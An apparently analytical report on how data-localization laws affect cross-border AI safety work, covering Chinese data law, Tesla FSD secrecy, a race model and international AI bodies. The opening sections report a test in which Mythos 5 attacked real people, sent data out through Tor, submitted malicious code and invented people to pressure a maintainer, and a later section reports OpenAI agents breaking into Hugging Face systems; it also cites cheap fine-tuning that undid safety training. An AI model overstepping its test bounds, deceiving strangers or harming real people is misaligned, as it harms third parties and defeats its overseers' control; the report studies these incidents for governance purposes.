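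On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

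This case involved several exchanges between Britain and the United States. Anthropic, an American company, gave AISI, a British government body, access to a model with some safeguards removed. The US government had restricted the supply of Mythos to foreigners only weeks earlier, so an exemption or a licence presumably covered AISI. When the test went wrong, AISI contacted the American code-hosting company GitHub, which helped it remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users involved. AISI also planned an outside review by METR, an American research group.

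AISI and Anthropic both had access to records of the runs, and each published its own analysis on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the nine runs in which Mythos 5 overstepped, out of the 43 that AISI gave it. The transcripts would have included real people's usernames and messages, so British privacy law applied to AISI's handling of them. There is no sign that the law delayed the work. AISI published its first account on 4 August, a week after discovering the incident.

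The British analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), went beyond the original records by rebuilding the test as a simulation and running it repeatedly. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour.

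Because the simulation contains no real victims, an institute in another country could repeat the experiment without obtaining anyone's personal data, if the developer gave it access to the model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic later withheld a new model from AISI before release. This may be because the company had paused some outside security tests after the incident. According to eWeek, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of its own simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. An institute without pre-release access has to rely on the developer's own results for such an improvement.

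This case probably shows cooperation at its easiest. Britain and the United States are close allies, the developer was willing, and AISI chose to disclose what happened. Based on the published facts, neither the European nor the Californian law would clearly have required a report, since nobody was hurt and the agent deceived a stranger rather than its developer during a test.

### Chinese data and foreign authorities

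The same investigation would have been harder if the key records had been in China. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law both forbid anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities. The Data Security Law covers data of every kind, so removing people's names does not remove the need for approval. Companies that break it can be fined up to 5 million yuan in serious cases.

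Whether these limits apply to AI safety work depends mostly on which body requests the records. AISI does research and can't punish anybody, so a Chinese developer could argue that it isn't a law-enforcement body. That argument is harder to make for the EU's AI Office, which can fine developers, because the Chinese term for law enforcement commonly includes the work of administrative regulators. CAISI is harder to classify. It does technical research, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls against Chinese companies. A cautious company would ask for approval before sending records to either the AI Office or CAISI.

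The limits have little effect on testing a finished model. When AISI downloads an open-weight Chinese model and runs it in London, the answers are never stored in China. A Chinese company could usually still report an incident to the AI Office using logs it keeps in Europe. The limits matter when investigators want to know why the model behaved as it did, because the training records and internal test results are likely to be on Chinese servers. The company would need official approval to send them abroad, and possibly a security assessment if they contained personal or important data. Officials could refuse on security grounds or take longer than a European reporting deadline allows.

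### The safety evidence for Tesla's driving system

No European rule stops a Dutch regulator from sending a road-safety assessment to Germany, yet outsiders can't see the assessment of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the supervised system in April 2026 and has since promoted it across the EU, but it won't explain how it measured safety or why it found the system safe enough. RDW says publication would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets, according to *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026).

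Emails obtained by the two Reuters journalists show that Tesla had pressed for secrecy since late 2024. In April 2025 it asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release documents about the system. RDW maintains that it made its own decision to protect the company's secrets.

European regulators have shared evidence about Tesla's FSD across borders, but independent researchers can't study it. According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉施压，欧洲监管机构对FSD安全测评数据保密* (2026), regulators in six countries besides the Netherlands, including Germany, Denmark and Norway, also refuse to publish test data on the system, and the withheld material includes some from RDW, the Dutch vehicle regulator.

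Some secrecy is reasonable, because a company may share more about its software if it trusts the regulator not to pass the details to competitors. But RDW says it did its own extensive testing on closed tracks and public roads, and describing those tests and reporting the number of times a driver had to intervene would reveal little about how the software works. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, told Reuters that the tests and results should be public.

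Independent checking matters here because Tesla had given its exaggerated American safety figures to several European regulators. For cars using FSD, Tesla counted only crashes serious enough to set off an airbag, but it compared them with a national rate that included minor crashes. It also compared its fairly new cars with an American fleet more than 12 years old on average. RDW says it didn't rely on those figures, but nobody outside can check what it relied on instead without seeing its results.

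European governments have reached different conclusions about Tesla's FSD system. France has said it will not approve it, citing speeding and weak checks on whether drivers are paying attention, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Hurdles in China & Secrecy in Europe*. Publishing the Dutch tests would help outsiders judge whether the French objections are sound, but no change to data localization rules would get them published.

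## Whether separate data regimes ease or sharpen AI rivalry

Data rules seldom prevent safety testing, but they might affect safety indirectly by changing how countries compete. Critics fear that separate data regimes will lead to secrecy, rival national programmes and clashing standards. Defenders hope this separation will keep power over AI from concentrating in one or two countries. Both arguments are mostly theoretical, because nobody has measured how a data rule changes the precautions developers take. Diplomacy in 2026, which offers some evidence, followed political alignment more closely than data rules.

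### How fragmentation might make AI less safe

Separate data regimes could leave governments knowing less about what their rivals can build. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 to give all governments the same evidence. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Secretary-General António Guterres as saying that the world cannot govern what it does not understand.

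Even under separate data regimes, a model's abilities are hard to hide once outsiders can use it. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that British and American testers published their assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability a week after Moonshot released the model. If a developer keeps a model for itself, commercial secrecy hides its abilities whatever the data laws are.

Barriers may also push people towards models nobody supervises. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that if open-weight models are limited and there is no supervised alternative, users turn to smuggled chips, offshore providers or copies on private machines. A data rule could have a similar effect. A bank that can't send records abroad may download a model instead, and then no provider watches for misuse. Gomes cites research in which ten hostile training examples, costing less than $0.20,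 undid a model's safety training.

The evidence for displacement is indirect. Gomes points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in eight months, and to a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% knew or suspected that staff were using banned AI tools. Both show people evading restrictions, but not that the restrictions left more people using AI unsupervised than before, and neither concerns data law. The cheap attack also worked on a closed model that OpenAI let customers adapt, so keeping weights private doesn't remove the weakness. The claim that data rules lead to dangerous models rests on reasoning alone, and the reasoning has a gap. A bank that wants to keep its records in its own country has little reason to remove a model's safeguards, and someone who does want to remove them can download the model whatever the data rules are.

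Gomes's remedy would work across data borders. New chips would keep tamper-resistant records of training, so a developer could prove that a run used less than a given amount of computing without revealing the data. Only the proof would need to leave the country. But older chips would stay in use for years, and most existing secure hardware relies on ordinary processors, which ran language models about 12 times more slowly than AI chips in one set of tests. Gomes also proposes an international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's.

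Data borders might also encourage more countries to build their own models. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry defends both "digital sovereignty" and every country's right to the basic capabilities for independent AI development. But most national models adapt a foreign one, and according to Woodward and Rogoyski, two countries control about 90% of frontier computing power. Changing a data law does little to alter that share, so few of these national programmes are likely to compete for the lead.

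### What a race model implies about data barriers

More competitors would matter for safety if they led one another to cut corners. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of such a race. Each of n teams has a random level of ability, c, between 0 and μ. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

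score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and only that team's precautions affect the outcome. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A larger μ means that skill matters more compared with cutting corners.

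Armstrong and colleagues find the safety levels at which no team would gain by changing its own choice. They do this for teams that know nobody's ability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody's ability known | Own ability known | Everyone's ability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
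| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every case shown, but can lower it when skill matters much more and each team knows only its own ability. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

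In the model, a race is always safest when teams know no one's ability, including their own, but this poorly describes today's developers, who test their own models and one another's. A data barrier would more plausibly move them from knowing everyone's ability towards knowing only their own. In the table, that change makes no difference at e = 1 and raises the risk at e = 0.5, but with two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, it lowers the risk from 42% to 33%. The model therefore does not generally support the claim that hiding rivals' abilities makes a race more dangerous.

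A barrier could also change the size of the lead. Suppose everyone's ability is known and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. The second team can win only by cutting its safety below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader can add precautions until these are equal:

s − Δ = s(1 − e), so s = Δ / e

With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. A data rule that set the second team back by 0.1 would cut the risk to 20%, while one that set the leader back by 0.1 would raise it to 60%. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss data rules, but these results follow from their assumptions. In practice the change in risk would probably be small, since frontier developers train mostly on public text that these rules hardly affect.

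Hostility matters more in the model. If separate data regimes raised hostility (e) from 0.5 to 1 between two teams that know each other's ability, the risk would rise from 42% to 67%. No study shows whether data barriers make governments more hostile or only reflect existing hostility.

The model leaves out regulators, inspections and accidents along the way, and its teams learn nothing from one another's safety research. The information in it is about ability, so it is not an argument against sharing incident reports or test methods. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can hinder trust and agreements. Their percentages follow from their assumptions and can't be used as estimates of real danger.

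### How separate regimes might make AI safer

The US Justice Department's bulk-data rule is meant to keep hostile states from pooling Americans' records. Such barriers slow lawful pooling but don't stop theft. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, in September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Localization can also make pooling easier at home, because police and ministries can more readily get records stored in their own country.

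Another argument is that data laws give more governments influence over developers. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Guterres making the broader case in Shanghai in July 2026: "Every nation needs a seat at the table." Ireland's privacy regulator had such influence when Meta put off training on European posts for eleven months. But its power came from rules on personal data, which gave it no say over whether a model could help with a cyberattack. A country with a small market has even less power, because a developer can leave more easily.

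Woodward and Rogoyski object to relying on a single supplier, after the American order of June 2026 cut off users in allied countries without warning. Besides the open-weight hedge, they recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access and pool their capabilities with neighbours. A data law alone achieves neither. Strict national rules might even obstruct pooling, since partners who build a model together may need to share data. A data regime shared across a bloc would suit pooling better.

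Separate data regimes let governments try different rules. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes the view that many centres of authority are more creative than one, because each can experiment and copy what works elsewhere. Data law has provided many such experiments, but the idea that they make AI safer is still a hypothesis. Researchers have so far used them to study data centres, patents and investment, and have not compared how often AI systems cause harm under different regimes.

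### One governing body or several

Countries can join the same safety body or rival ones whether or not their data laws match. Cihon and colleagues write about fragmented institutions, so their findings apply to data rules only by analogy. They draw on the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements.

That history gives some support to the case for a central body. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons in place of older chemicals. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, so the treaty worked against the aims of other environmental treaties until governments amended it. Attending several separate bodies also costs more than attending one, which keeps poorer countries and campaign groups away.

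But central bodies are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Large agreements also tend to be weak, because each demanding rule gives some countries a reason to stay out. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement limited its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a vote in the Senate.

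Countries can also choose among several forums for the one that suits them. This can break a deadlock, as when campaigners took the landmine ban to a new forum, but it can also let a powerful state avoid firm rules. Cihon and colleagues conclude that design matters more than the number of bodies, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. They advise watching whether the bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies coordinate and whether anyone fills the gaps.

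The bodies active in 2026 overlapped with little open conflict. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later. Xinhua reported that by November it had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. The agreement aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but the work China has announced is mostly meant to spread the technology. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) mentions 5,000 training places over five years. This work barely overlaps with that of the network of ten safety institutes, which develops testing methods.

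China Economic Review, citing the business magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. WAICO and the UN are not obviously at odds, since Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that China's president, Xi Jinping, proposed in 2023. The UN had opened its own forum ten days before the signing, a two-day Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva (Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026)). By November, new co-chairs were planning a second, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

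The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has begun to fill a gap by assessing incidents. Its 40 experts come from every region, including countries with very different data laws. In September it published a brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on an episode in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. The brief attributes the episode to neglected security practices, but warns that current training can also lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Woodward and Rogoyski see a failure to contain systems that did as they were told, and reject the idea that the models went rogue.

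Shared evidence evidently doesn't guarantee a shared interpretation. The panel could also examine this case because OpenAI disclosed it, which a more secretive company might not have. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel needs both scientific credibility and political legitimacy to keep its authority.

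### Whether cooperation follows data rules or alliances

If data regimes determined who worked together, countries with similar rules would join the same groups. The table compares group membership with Kässi and Lehdonvirta's ratings, which run from 0 (no conditions on exporting personal data) to 6 (government control of every transfer). Pax Silica is an American-led group on AI and chip supply chains. The membership data come from Starr (2026), *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*.

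| Group | Examples at levels 0 to 3 | Examples at levels 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Network of ten safety institutes | United States (0), Australia (2), Japan (3) | European Union (4) |
| Pax Silica | United States (0), India (1), Australia (2), Japan (3) | European Union (4) |
| WAICO | South Africa (2) | China (6) |

Each group mixes lighter and heavier regimes. The two that include the United States consist largely of its allies and partners, while WAICO's original signatories include Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela. Trade agreements on data don't predict membership either. Japan, South Korea and Australia share data clauses with China through the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, but none was among the 29 original signatories of WAICO. Indonesia agreed in 2025 to recognise American data protection as adequate, and joined WAICO a year later.

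But political alignment is only a rough guide to which groups a country joins. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of safety institutes, and Kazakhstan to both WAICO and Pax Silica. Indonesia's economics minister, Airlangga Hartarto, told reporters that the Chinese and American initiatives were "not necessarily at odds". The comparison can't rule out some influence from data law, because there are so few groups and because China and Russia combine strict data rules with hostility to Washington. A country can also join a group without sharing anything sensitive with its other members.

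China and the United States both promote free data flow selectively. China's original proposal for WAICO included removing barriers to the flow of talent and data, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. But when Xi welcomed a new World Data Organization in March 2026, he promised a "secure, orderly flow", which leaves room for China's approval procedures (The Star's *Chinese President Xi welcomes World Data Organization* (2026)). The European Union has kept both its data-transfer rules and its place in the network of safety institutes, so the United States has not made looser data rules a condition of cooperating on safety.

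The United States and China are rivals at opposite ends of the data scale, but they have begun to cooperate on AI incidents. Their leaders' talks in Beijing in May 2026 ended with nothing signed (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September the two governments held their first AI dialogue, while President Trump publicly rejected guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Days later they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to meet again in November. It is unclear whether that meeting took place.

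ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which mention the channel for reporting incidents without defining an incident or specifying what either side must report. The two governments were more likely motivated by fear of an accident neither could contain than by any similarity in their laws. Chinese data law need not block such a channel, because the government approves companies' disclosures and would decide what to pass on.
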